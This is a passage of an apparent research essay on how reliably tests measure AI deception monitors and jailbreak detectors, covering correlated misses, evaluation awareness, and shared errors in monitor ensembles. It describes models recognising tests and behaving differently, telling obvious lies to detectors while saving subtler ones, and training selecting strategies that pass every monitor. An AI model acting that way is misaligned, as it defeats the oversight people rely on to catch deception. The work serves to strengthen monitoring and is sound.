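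The formula matches the variance of the miss rate, so it is only approximate for a perfect record, and its accuracy depends on how misses are distributed across scenarios. If a few scenarios have a blind spot that causes a miss about half the time and the rest have none, an exact calculation also gives a bound of 7.5%. If the scenarios' miss rates follow a beta distribution, the bound is about 2.2%, because the misses would be spread over more scenarios and a perfect record would be less likely. The higher figure is safer if the concern is a shared strategy.

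Adding runs to the same scenarios barely increases the effective sample size, which can never exceed the number of scenarios divided by ρ. Cutting the runs per scenario from 500 to 5 uses 1% of the compute and lowers the effective sample size only from 40 to 33. If the operator instead spread the 10,000 runs over 2,000 scenarios, the effective sample size would be about 3,300 and the bound would be 0.09%.

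What counts as a group depends on the question. An operator who cares only about these 20 scenarios has measured each one well, since 500 runs give a bound of 0.6%. For new tasks, each scenario is a group. But if the model used the same strategy in all 20, the whole test may be a single group. With k = 10,000 and ρ = 0.5, that group provides only as much information as about two independent tests.

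A test of only one strategy doesn't bound the detection rate for any other. A detector that catches strategy A 10,000 times could still miss strategy B every time. To get a statistical bound that covers untested strategies, researchers would have to draw the tested ones at random from all those the model might use. In practice, they choose strategies they can think of, produce and label.

### What tests of deception detectors have sampled

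Researchers rarely report how many strategies a test contains, so a reader has to count scenarios, prompts or types of lie instead. The number of scenarios may differ from the number of strategies, because many scenarios may share one strategy and a single scenario may produce several.

In 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a widely used set of linear probes for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. It trained them on pairs of prompts that told the model to be honest or to deceive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) lists an "AI liar", insider trading, deliberate underperformance and role-play among the settings in Apollo's tests, so the tests cover at least four distinct kinds of deception.

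Apollo reported that its probes caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the released code didn't set the threshold as the paper described. The probe scores a response by averaging its token scores, but the code chose the threshold from the scores of individual tokens. Correcting this lowered the detection rate on the role-play examples from 96% to 73.2%. Testing more transcripts wouldn't have revealed the error, because the same threshold applied to all of them.

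Cooney and colleagues also trained Apollo's type of probe on newer models. Its median balanced accuracy was 0.85 on prompted lies and 0.52 on trained-in lies, which is close to guessing. The test of prompted lies was fairly diverse, with about 5,000 samples from 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. If half the samples were lies and ρ was 0.5 within a prompt, the lies were equivalent to about 125 independent tests. The trained-in lies covered only seven kinds of hidden behaviour, in versions of two closely related models.

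Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, question whether such examples are deception. They don't test a detector, so they report no detection rate. They focus on strategic deception, in which a model tries to make someone believe something false to achieve a goal. They argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, and describe three ways a label can be wrong.

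A model may mislead people by reflex, for example because training taught it to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice. It may also be playing a part. One common test casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President, and Gemini 2.5 Pro responded as if writing a novel, describing its own posture and tone of voice. The prompt may also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim, so its false answers may have been sincere.

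Researchers usually produce all of a dataset's examples in the same way, so any of these problems can invalidate the whole dataset. Label errors are then as correlated as misses are. A detector that catches reflexes may also miss plans, so a high detection rate on reflexes doesn't establish the rate on plans.

Labelling also favours deception that researchers can already recognise. They often confirm that a model lied by reading its chain of thought, which misses any lie the model doesn't mention there. Cooney and colleagues, who use this approach, acknowledge that it is circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says requires a lie detection method that already works on that model. A strategy that defeats every such method never enters the test, so the measured detection rate is likely to be too high.

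### Two tests from October 2026

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) avoid some of these problems by comparing what an agent told its user with a record of what it had done. They gave nine models everyday jobs in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, and put the agents under pressure, for instance with a conflicting order from an authority or a corrupted file. In one run, an agent couldn't forward an email with a return label, so it wrote its own file, gave it the original name and told the user it had sent the label.

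The benchmark has 477 variants of 257 tasks, but its test of detectors is much narrower. The researchers fed transcripts from Google's Gemini models to GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open model, and trained probes on its activations. Of the 39 deceptive transcripts in the test, 37 were falsification, meaning an explicit false claim. Only two involved the benchmark's other kinds of deception, which are leaving out a known problem and describing it evasively.

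The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random deceptive case a higher score than a random honest one, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. But at a 1% false-positive rate, the probe caught 18.9% of the 37 transcripts. It caught 56.8% at 2% and all of them at 5%. Even if the 37 cases were independent, the true detection rate at the 1% setting could be from about 8% to 35%.

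Zhang and colleagues also count a detection once per transcript but a false positive once per turn, and the benchmark's runs averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent across turns, a 1% rate per turn would flag about 15% of honest 16-turn runs. If they tended to occur in the same runs, the share would be lower.

Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, labeled the transcripts, judging each one three times. Three votes can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time, just as averaging the answers of identical models did little to correct their shared errors.

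In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a much larger dataset of 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of examples. They labelled each transcript by whether it contained a statement that the model should know to be false. This avoids having to prove intent, but it leaves out statements that mislead without being false.

The probes were tested on agents doing ordinary jobs. In some runs, the agent was also instructed to carry out a harmful side task that the user hadn't requested. One test used 14 scenarios, with 25 honest runs and 25 side-task runs of each. The probes' best AUROC was 0.987, slightly above that of the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions.

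The 350 side-task runs would be equivalent to about 27 independent runs if the correlation ρ between runs in the same scenario were 0.5, or about 100 if it were 0.1. The 95% intervals come from resampling runs, so they account for the similarity between steps in the same run, but not for how the results might have differed with 14 other scenarios.

A second test is larger but may be narrower, because it included only four kinds of sabotage. It ran each of 628 jobs with four different side tasks, for a total of 2,512 runs with sabotage. If runs with the same side task had a correlation of 0.1, the 2,512 runs would provide about as much information as 40 independent ones. Nobody has published this correlation for either test, so these figures only illustrate how much it matters. The agents in both tests were following instructions, so neither test shows how well the probes would catch a strategy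 that a model learned on its own.

The same paper gives newer results on trained-in lies, on which the probes of Cooney and colleagues had failed. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight models that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, seven of them from the earlier study. AUROC was above 0.9 for five models and just over 0.8 for two. It was only 0.63 for a model that deliberately underperforms at maths, which the median of about 0.91 does not show. This score may be low because the model did not believe it had the goal when the researchers asked, in which case its denial was not a lie. When they put an example of its hidden behaviour in the prompt, AUROC rose to 0.93.

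The result for the eighth model depended on one line of the prompt. When the prompt said the user was an enterprise customer, the model steered questions about computer chips towards a fictional company and denied doing so. With free users, it behaved like the original model. At a 2% false-positive rate, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of those to free users, which is no better than chance. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that with free users the model doesn't believe it has the goal, so its denial isn't a lie. But an auditor who tested the model only with free users could run it 10,000 times and wrongly conclude that it had no hidden goal.

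| Test | Model tested | Source of the deceptive examples | Detection rate | Kinds of deception behind that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probes, 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | Role-play prompts | 96% at 1% false positives; 73.2% after the correction by Cooney and colleagues | 1, of at least 4 in the study |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, hidden goal | Qwen3.6-27B, with extra training | Training to pursue a goal and deny it | 94% or 2%, depending on the prompt, at 2% false positives | 1, of 8 trained models |
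| Zhang and colleagues, falsification | Gemini, with transcripts replayed through GLM-4.7-Flash | Pressure during simulated app tasks | 18.9% at 1% false positives per turn; 56.8% at 2% | 1, of 3 in the benchmark |

The rates in the table can't be used to rank the detectors, because the tests differ in almost every respect. Each rate was measured on one kind of deception, so it is weak evidence of how well a detector would work on a deployed model whose copies may all share another kind. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors tested on an earlier benchmark often failed to generalize from one type of lie to another, particularly when a reader couldn't identify the lie from the transcript alone.

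### Coverage by attack family

Research on jailbreaks has gone further in reporting results by strategy. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani et al., November 2026) used 12 published families of jailbreaks, each with its own way of constructing the prompt, to test detectors that read a model's internal signals. The study set one detector's threshold on real users' prompts so that it should flag about 5% of harmless ones.

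| Protected model | Mean detection rate over 12 families | Best family | Worst family | Families below 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 57.0% | 96.3% | 3.4% | 2 |
| Llama 3 | 74.2% | 95.6% | 0.2% | 1 |
| Mistral | 60.8% | 100% | 10.8% | 2 |
| Vicuna | 55.4% | 92.2% | 2.6% | 2 |

The mean predicts the result only if attackers use the 12 families equally. If w_i is the share of attacks from family i and d_i is the detection rate for that family, then

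overall detection rate = Σ w_i·d_i

The average detection rate in a test depends on how its designers weight the attack families, but attackers choose their own mix in use. On Llama 3, the miss rate is about 26% if attackers use all families equally and 99.8% if they all use the worst one. An operator can calculate the detection rate for any mix from a table of d_i, whereas the average is correct only for some mixes. The detection rate for the worst family is also a lower limit for every mix of the tested families.

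This matters even more for a deception monitor, because copies of a model might all use the same strategy, which would put nearly all the weight on one row of the table. The operator doesn't know in advance which row that will be, or whether the table includes the strategy.

The worst family on Llama 3 also had a small effective sample size. Its 500 prompts all made the same underlying request, so the low detection rate might have come from something peculiar to that request. To check, Tehabsim and colleagues built 850 new prompts of the same type, each with a different request, and the detector caught 0.7% of them. The failure was therefore due to the type of attack, and the new prompts are much better evidence of that than another 850 versions of the original request would have been.

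Prompts from one family tend to succeed or fail together because the detector gives them similar scores. On Llama 2, the detector caught 11.4% of one family at a threshold that flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts. At a slightly lower threshold, it caught the whole family and flagged 7.6% of harmless prompts. Small changes in the detector can have the same effect. It works partly by comparing each new prompt with a bank of example prompts. On Mistral, its detection rate for one family ranged from 0% to 100% across random draws of these examples, even though the jailbreak prompts stayed the same.

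This is close to perfect correlation, and the hidden common cause is how the detector was built. An operator who built one such detector and tested it on 500 prompts from the family could get almost any result. The average AUROC over all 12 families changed relatively little from draw to draw, so the operator could not spot the problem from that average.

An operator who knows which family fails may be able to repair that specific weakness. On Llama 3, adding examples of the worst family to the bank raised that family's detection rate from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other 11 families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same kind of repair made detection worse overall, cutting the average for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. An operator who repairs one weakness therefore has to test all the families again.

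A table of detection rates by attack family still covers only known attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues point out that their confidence intervals don't measure how well the detectors would handle new strategies. Their attackers also didn't adapt to the detectors, so the results may overstate how well the detectors would perform against someone actively trying to evade them.

### When every test copy recognises the test

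Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, every copy in the test can mislead the operator in the same direction. Suppose a model deceives its overseers undetected in 5% of real sessions but never does so in sessions that look like tests. An operator who runs 10,000 recognisable tests will find no misses and calculate an upper bound of 0.03% on the miss rate. Running a million tests would lower the bound further, but the rate in real sessions would still be 5%.

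In statistical terms, this is bias. If the test's miss rate differs from the real one by an amount b, the average squared error of the estimate is

b² + m(1 − m)/n_eff

where m is the miss rate in the test. More independent tests shrink the second term but leave b² unchanged. A larger and more varied set of scenarios doesn't help if the model recognises all of them.

In September, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell evaluations from real use in *EvalDetectBench*. They showed 12 models a total of 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked several questions about where each came from. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest.

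The scores may partly reflect recognition of writing style. The identity of the model that wrote a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in the answers about real use, so EvalDetectBench adjusted for it. The study measured what models can do when asked, not whether they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer, so it gives no value for b.

Even an imperfect AUROC of 0.89 could be enough to make a test misleading. If the model's suspicion scores follow bell curves of equal width for tests and real sessions, and it misbehaves only when it is confident that a session is real, it could set its cut-off to misbehave in only 1% of tests but about 28% of real sessions. In 10,000 varied tests, the operator would still see it misbehave about 100 times. But if those tests came from 20 scenarios, and all runs of a scenario looked alike to the model, the operator would have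 an 82% chance of seeing no misbehavior. This is a rough calculation based on how well a model can tell tests from real sessions, and no one has shown that a current model behaves this way.

Some evidence suggests that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering the internal signals linked to evaluation awareness changed models' safety-relevant behaviour. They also cite Anthropic's report that the share of evaluations in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. Cooney and colleagues refer to a March 2026 report of an open-weight model that games tests designed to tempt it into misbehaving.

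Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may take actions it would avoid if it thought they had real effects, as Mythos 5 may have done when it attacked real systems. The test would then overstate the danger. Whether a test overstates or understates the danger, the error is hard to notice because all copies share it.

A measured detection rate depends on how a model deceives as well as whether it does. Cooney and colleagues warn that a capable model might tell obvious lies when a lie detector is being tested and save subtler ones for real use. The detector would then catch every lie in the test but far fewer afterwards. As of June 2026, they knew of no direct study of this.

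Some tests for deception are easy to recognise. Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of the person most likely to have written a prompt. It often answered "AI safety researcher" for prompts from a popular honesty benchmark, but rarely for prompts from real applications. The question may have led the model to consider whether the setting was artificial, so the result doesn't show that it had already identified the prompts as tests.

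### Testing and reporting in practice

A test report should give the number of independent groups behind each rate. For a deception monitor, this means counting models, training runs, scenarios and kinds of deception as well as transcripts. If the monitor missed any deception, researchers can estimate ρ from how much the miss rate varies between scenarios, after subtracting the variation expected by chance. They can also calculate intervals by resampling whole scenarios instead of single runs, so that the intervals reflect the choice of scenarios. With only four or five groups, even those intervals are unreliable.

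Sampling across training runs is the most expensive part. If 5% of training runs produce a strategy that the monitor misses, a developer needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of including at least one. No company can train 59 frontier models for this purpose. Researchers can instead repeat the later stages of training from one base model, with different random seeds and data. But these versions share a base, so their misses may also be correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, any number of versions gives at most as much information about the miss rate as two independent models. Smaller models from several developers add variety, although their results may not hold for large models.

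A company needs to test its monitor both on models from other training runs and on the model it has deployed. Tests on other runs show how often the monitor fails on models of that general kind, which helps the company plan monitoring for its next model. Tests on the deployed model show how the monitor handles that model's existing behaviour, and they are needed because the model may be one of the rare cases that a sample of other models missed.

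The report should give the detection rate for the worst strategy alongside the mean, and the number of cases behind it. The lowest of several rates from small samples can be low by chance. If a monitor catches 90% of cases under every strategy, and a test has 12 strategies with 20 cases each, there is a 41% chance that at least one strategy will show a detection rate of 75% or lower. Researchers can guard against this by retesting the apparent worst strategy on new cases, as Tehabsim and colleagues did.

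False-positive rates need the same care. Tehabsim and colleagues used a tidy set of written instructions to set the threshold of the detector in the table above, aiming for a 5% false-positive rate. The detector then flagged between 12% and 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. The detection rate and the false-positive rate should use the same threshold and the same unit, whether a turn or a whole session, and the harmless cases should come from the kind of traffic that the monitor will see.

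To limit evaluation awareness, a company can build tests from real sessions and measure how easily the model tells them apart from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* includes software for this. If the model can't tell them apart even when researchers ask it directly, a large bias is less likely, although the model might be concealing this ability. If it can tell them apart easily, the report should say so next to the detection rate.

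A detection rate also applies only to the version of the model that the researchers tested. Cooney and colleagues trained a separate Apollo-type probe for each of their models. Its balanced accuracy was 0.95 on Qwen 3.5 27B and 0.84 on Qwen 3.6 27B, so the average of its two error rates more than tripled. Another detector improved slightly between these versions, from 0.76 to 0.80. An update can therefore make one monitor more accurate and another less so. Because the update reaches every copy, a company should repeat the tests before it relies on the old rate.

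## Whether several monitors fail together

A company that can't remove every blind spot from a monitor can add a second monitor and raise an alert if either one flags a case. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of bad cases. If their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. To allow for correlation, let X equal 1 when the first monitor misses a case and Y equal 1 when the second does. The chance that both miss is the average of XY, which is the product of the two miss rates plus the covariance. If both monitors have miss rate m, that comes to

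m² + ρm(1 − m)

Here ρ is the correlation between two monitors' misses on the same cases, whereas in earlier sections it described one monitor's misses across different attempts. If each monitor misses m = 10% of bad cases and ρ = 0.5, both miss 5.5% of them. Adding the second monitor cuts misses by nearly half, but an independent one would cut them by nine-tenths. When the first monitor misses a case, the second also misses it 55% of the time.

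The true gain is smaller still, because the monitors' false alarms also add up. If each monitor flags 1% of harmless cases, the pair can flag up to 2%. A company that wants to stay at 1% has to raise both thresholds, and then each monitor misses more attacks.

Many systems instead run their monitors in sequence. At Anthropic and OpenAI, a probe that needs little computing screens most traffic, and a stronger model examines mainly what the probe flags. A bad case then gets through if either stage misses it. If each stage misses 10% of bad cases, 19% get through when the misses are independent and 14.5% when ρ is 0.5. Correlation lowers the total because more of the misses fall on the same cases. The second stage reduces false alarms and the amount of computing needed, but it can't recover what the probe missed. OpenAI also gives its reviewer a random 5% sample of unflagged activity, which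 provides some chance of catching those cases.

With three or more monitors, the pairwise correlation no longer determines the answer. If three monitors each miss 10% of cases and every pair jointly misses 5.5%, all three may miss anything from 1% to 5.5%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) applies this classical result to groups of language models and recommends counting directly how often every model fails. Without such a count, an operator has to assume something about the cause of the correlation. Prifti, De Meo and Provetti (2026), in *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes*, a paper on software development with AI agents, assume a "common shock". With probability ρ, all the checkers succeed or fail together, and otherwise they act independently. The chance that all K of them miss is then

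m^K + ρ(m − m^K)

For two monitors, this formula matches the first. For ten monitors with m = 10% and ρ = 0.5, it gives a joint miss rate of 5%, so the last eight add almost nothing. With the same m and ρ, the earlier beta-binomial model gives 1.3% for ten monitors.

### Why separately built systems fail on the same cases

Engineers faced this problem long before language models, in N-version programming. Several teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. The method depends on the teams making different mistakes. Its cost kept it mostly within safety-critical fields, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with it again now that language models can write many versions cheaply.

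Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed how versions can fail together even if the teams never meet. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written version fails on input x. Two teams work independently, so both versions fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs works as it did for the hidden miss rate r earlier:

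E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Separate versions therefore fail together more often than independence predicts whenever some inputs are harder than others.

Suppose two monitors each miss a random half of the hardest 20% of cases, independently of each other, and catch all the others. Each misses 10% of all cases, and both miss 0.2 × 0.5², or 5%. That is five times the rate expected if their misses were independent across all cases, and it corresponds to a correlation of ρ = 0.44. Each additional monitor of this kind would halve the joint miss rate, so a third would lower it to 2.5%. With full independence, each would cut the rate by a factor of ten. If all the monitors missed the same 10% of cases, adding more would not help.

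Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, showed that choosing inputs and choosing programs play exactly matching roles in the theory. They also extended it to teams that use different methods. If method A fails on input x with probability θ_A(x) and method B with probability θ_B(x), the chance of joint failure is

E[θ_A·θ_B] = m_A·m_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

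A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If one monitor misses cases only within a certain 20% and the other only within a separate 20%, they never miss the same case, while independent monitors sometimes would. More generally, θ_A·θ_B is never greater than the average of θ_A² and θ_B², so a pair that mixes methods does at least as well as the average of the two pairs that use a single method. It can still do worse than the better of those pairs, for example if method B is less accurate.

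A deception monitor that uses a different method might read activations instead of written reasoning. A second model that reads the same reasoning with the same instructions is more like a second team using the same method.

### The experiment with 27 programs

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program from the same requirements. The researchers ran every version on a million automated tests and counted how often several versions failed on the same test. This happened substantially more often than it would have if the versions had failed independently. The researchers rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, though only for the problem they had used.

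Supporters of N-version programming objected strongly. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had examined only whether failures were statistically independent. Their result doesn't imply that several versions are no better than one. Under Eckhardt and Lee's theory, several versions may or may not be better than one, and their journal article gives a condition under which they are.

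Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments can't justify assuming independence when failures must be extremely rare. Suppose two monitors each miss one bad case in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same case one time in a million, and an operator would need about three million bad cases without a joint miss to support that figure. If the correlation between their misses, ρ, is only 0.01, the joint miss rate is eleven times as high. A company may therefore be able to show that each monitor is good without being able to show that their joint miss rate is as low as the product of their individual rates.

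### How far language models share errors

Many monitors are language models, so several may fail together if different models tend to make the same mistakes. In the experiment described earlier, Bhardwaj and colleagues found that two different models often failed the same mission, whether or not they came from the same vendor.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared errors among more than 350 models. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, 71 models had answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the average was 42%, and random choice would give 13%.

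Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they shared a developer or a base architecture. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they had different developers and architectures. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. A company that buys monitors from two suppliers may therefore get less variety than it expects.

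The 60% can't serve as a value of ρ, because it measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, and monitors that are wrong about a bad case always give the same answer: they pass it. For monitors, the relevant measure is how often both are wrong about the same case. Kim and colleagues' simulation of hiring comes closer to measuring this. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. Around 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants were probably a poor match for the job, so a good ranking would have rejected them at every firm.

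A measure called error consistency is easier to apply to monitors:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of cases on which two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if they were independent. If two monitors have the same miss rate, k calculated over bad cases equals ρ. In the opening example, the monitors are both right on 85.5% of bad cases and both wrong on 5.5%, so c_obs is 91%. c_exp is 82%, so k is 0.5.

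Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended this measure to distinguish between different wrong answers and to use the probabilities a model assigns to each option. By their measure, leading models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If that continues, replacing every monitor with a newer model could make each monitor more accurate but also make their mistakes more alike.

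Researchers also found that models are lenient towards models that resemble them. Nine models judged 39 others' answers to exam questions without seeing the correct answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated a smaller model from its own family correct 71% of the time and a more accurate Llama model correct 67% of the time. Across all nine judges, models more similar to the judge received higher scores, with a correlation between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. A deception monitor might be similarly quick to accept the reasoning of a model it resembles, but this is only a possibility, because judging exam answers is a different task.

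*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how much a panel of judges gains from its size. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so by the formula for effective sample size, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. The judges had to label how statements relate to each other, and about half of their unanimous errors came from answering "contradiction" too readily. Monitors that shared a bias like this would also make the same errors as each other.

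### When a vote does worse than one model

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026). The best model answered 90.5% correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper concludes that voting doesn't help when models fail together.

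Comparing the vote only with the best model slightly understates the value of voting. The 15 models averaged about 75%, so the vote did much better than a typical model and beat 11 of the 15. The researchers also knew which model was best only after scoring the answers. Correlation wasn't the only reason for the vote's result, since the weakest models' votes counted as much as the strongest models' votes.

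At least one of the 15 models was right on 300 of the 305 questions (98.4%). This doesn't help someone who needs a legal answer, because nothing indicates which model to believe. But a company with 15 monitors can raise an alert whenever any of them flags a case. It then misses only what all 15 miss, though it also gets every monitor's false alarms. All 15 models were wrong on the other five questions, whereas independent errors at the same rates would produce such a failure about once in three billion questions. Part of this shared failure came from the questions themselves, since one relied on a document the models hadn't received, one was ambiguous, and one depended on a disputed legal doctrine.

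How often all models fail on the same question varies greatly between tests. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* found that on MATH-500, a set of open-ended maths problems, all the models failed on 5.2% of questions. A statistical model fitted to the correlations predicted only about 40% of that rate. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at least one of 52 models answered each of 130 questions correctly, which puts the true rate of shared failure below about 3%. The science questions may look safer partly because they are multiple choice, and at least one of 52 models is likely to guess right. A monitor can also flag a bad case by luck, but a company can't rely on this against a strategy that every monitor scores as clearly harmless.

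### Comparing models with people

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compares how strongly forecasting errors correlate between AI models and between people. Three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, estimated the probability of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed the correlation. Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

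The contrast is weak evidence that models are more alike than people. Spiro took the human range from a 2014 paper by Mannes and colleagues rather than calculating it from individual people's forecasts on the same 568 questions. The study's definition of error also raises the models' figure. Suppose some events each have a 30% chance of happening, and two forecasters correctly say 30% every time. Both have an error of +0.3 when an event doesn't happen and −0.7 when it does, so their errors are perfectly correlated even though neither has made a mistake. People would show some of this effect too. A fair comparison needs the same questions and the same definition of error for both groups.

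### Shared errors and hard questions

If most shared errors come from hard questions, models may be less alike than the raw figures suggest. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, a working paper from August that hasn't been through peer review, tried to separate the two. It covers 395 models and 27,842 questions. The median agreement between two models, by Goel and colleagues' measure, was 0.498. Zinner then estimated a skill s_i for each model and two properties for each question, its difficulty b_j and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, a_j. The chance of a correct answer is

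σ(a_j·(s_i − b_j))

After this adjustment, the median correlation between the remaining errors was −0.018, or practically zero. Zinner concludes that high agreement alone isn't evidence that the models share a hidden flaw.

The paper has not been reviewed, only about 4% of the possible pairs of models had enough questions in common to compare, and the published data don't allow others to rerun the whole analysis. In a newer test, ten models answered the same 1,500 fresh questions, and a small correlation (ρ = 0.068) remained between different model families. Even a correlation that small would matter for accurate monitors. With that correlation, two monitors that each miss 1% of cases would both miss the same case nearly eight times as often as if they were independent.

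The near-zero result doesn't rule out frequent joint misses. In the earlier example, two monitors each miss half of the hardest 20% of bad cases, and their misses are independent once the case is known. The correlation would therefore be zero after a perfect adjustment for difficulty. Both monitors would still miss 5% of all bad cases, compared with 1% if their misses were independent overall, and the operator has to deal with those joint misses whatever their cause.

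The adjustment also doesn't show why a question is hard. It treats a question as hard if many models get it wrong, but they may do so because the question is obscure or because they all learned the same mistake from similar training text. An operator would need a different remedy for each cause. A lie that leaves no sign in a transcript will get past every monitor that reads only transcripts, but if the monitors miss a lie because they all learned from similar examples, a monitor trained on other examples might catch it.

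Zinner found one condition that did make models fail together. Joint failures became about 4.3 times as common when all the models received severely conflicting instructions. This was a deliberate stress test, so it doesn't show how often such conflicts arise in use. But it suggests that shared input can make models fail together, and monitors in an ensemble often read the same transcript.

### What selection does to an ensemble

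The calculations so far treat bad cases as random. They aren't random if developers penalise the behaviour their monitors flag, because training then leaves in place behaviour that the monitors miss and can reinforce it for passing them.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse a simple form of selection. A model writes K answers, several judges score each one, and the answer with the highest average score wins. Judge j's error on an answer has two parts,

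e_j = c + u_j

where c is common to all the judges and u_j is peculiar to one of them. Both parts average zero, and they are independent of each other. With J judges, the variance of the average error is

Var(c) + Var(u)/J

If the judges' shared error and each judge's independent error both have a variance of 0.5, one judge has a total error variance of 1, and the average of five judges has 0.6. Adding more judges can't bring the variance below 0.5 because averaging leaves the shared error in place, as it did with the answers of many copies.

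Selection favours answers that the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab prove that the score of the best-rated of K answers exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v·ln K) on average, leaving aside any constant bias, where v bounds how widely the judges' average error can vary. With v equal to the variances above, going from one judge to five lowers this limit by 23%, while increasing K from 10 to 1,000 raises it by 73%. The formula gives only an upper limit, but it shows how a longer search can outweigh a larger panel.

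Comparing the judges' scores won't reveal an error they all share. If three judges all give an answer 8 out of 10, the answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and all three overrate it by 3. An operator can treat disagreement between monitors as a reason to investigate, but unanimous approval may mean they all missed the same problem.

Finding errors that monitors share requires outside evidence of an answer's true quality, and that evidence can be wrong too. If a company checks its monitors against one stronger reviewer, each of the reviewer's mistakes looks like a mistake shared by all the monitors. Afrin and Shihab show that adding a second reviewer whose errors are unrelated to the first's can correct for this, but such reviewers may be hard to find. When Afrin and Shihab tried two outside judges from different model families, the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on school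 maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended requests.

They also tested ensembles on real answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 school maths problems, and they tried every possible panel from five judges. On the 120 problems kept for the final test, the full panel overstated the quality of the answer it selected significantly less than a single judge did. The share of selected answers that were correct rose by only 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores chose reliably better answers than a plain average. The model got only about 3% of its answers right, so the benefit might be larger or smaller with a stronger model.

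### Varied attackers and one selected strategy

The common-shock model shows why adding monitors helps less against strategies that have already passed several. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of possible strategies and ρ is 0.5. Then 5% of strategies lie in a blind spot that all the monitors share, and the remaining misses are independent across monitors. Of the strategies that pass one monitor, half lie in the shared blind spot. Of those that pass two, 91% do. Of those that pass five, more than 99.9% do, so a sixth monitor of the same kind would miss nearly all of them.

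The next comparison is between 1,000 people who each try a different strategy once and 1,000 copies that all use the same strategy. It assumes that training chooses the copies' strategy by trying a number of random candidates and keeping one that passes every monitor, if there is one. If no candidate passes, the monitors catch all the copies.

| Monitors | Average misses: 1,000 varied attempts | 1,000 copies, best of 10 candidates | 1,000 copies, best of 100 candidates |
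|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 651 | 1,000 |
| Two, ρ = 0.5 | 55 | 432 | 997 |
| Five, ρ = 0.5 | 50 | 401 | 994 |
| Two, independent | 10 | 96 | 634 |
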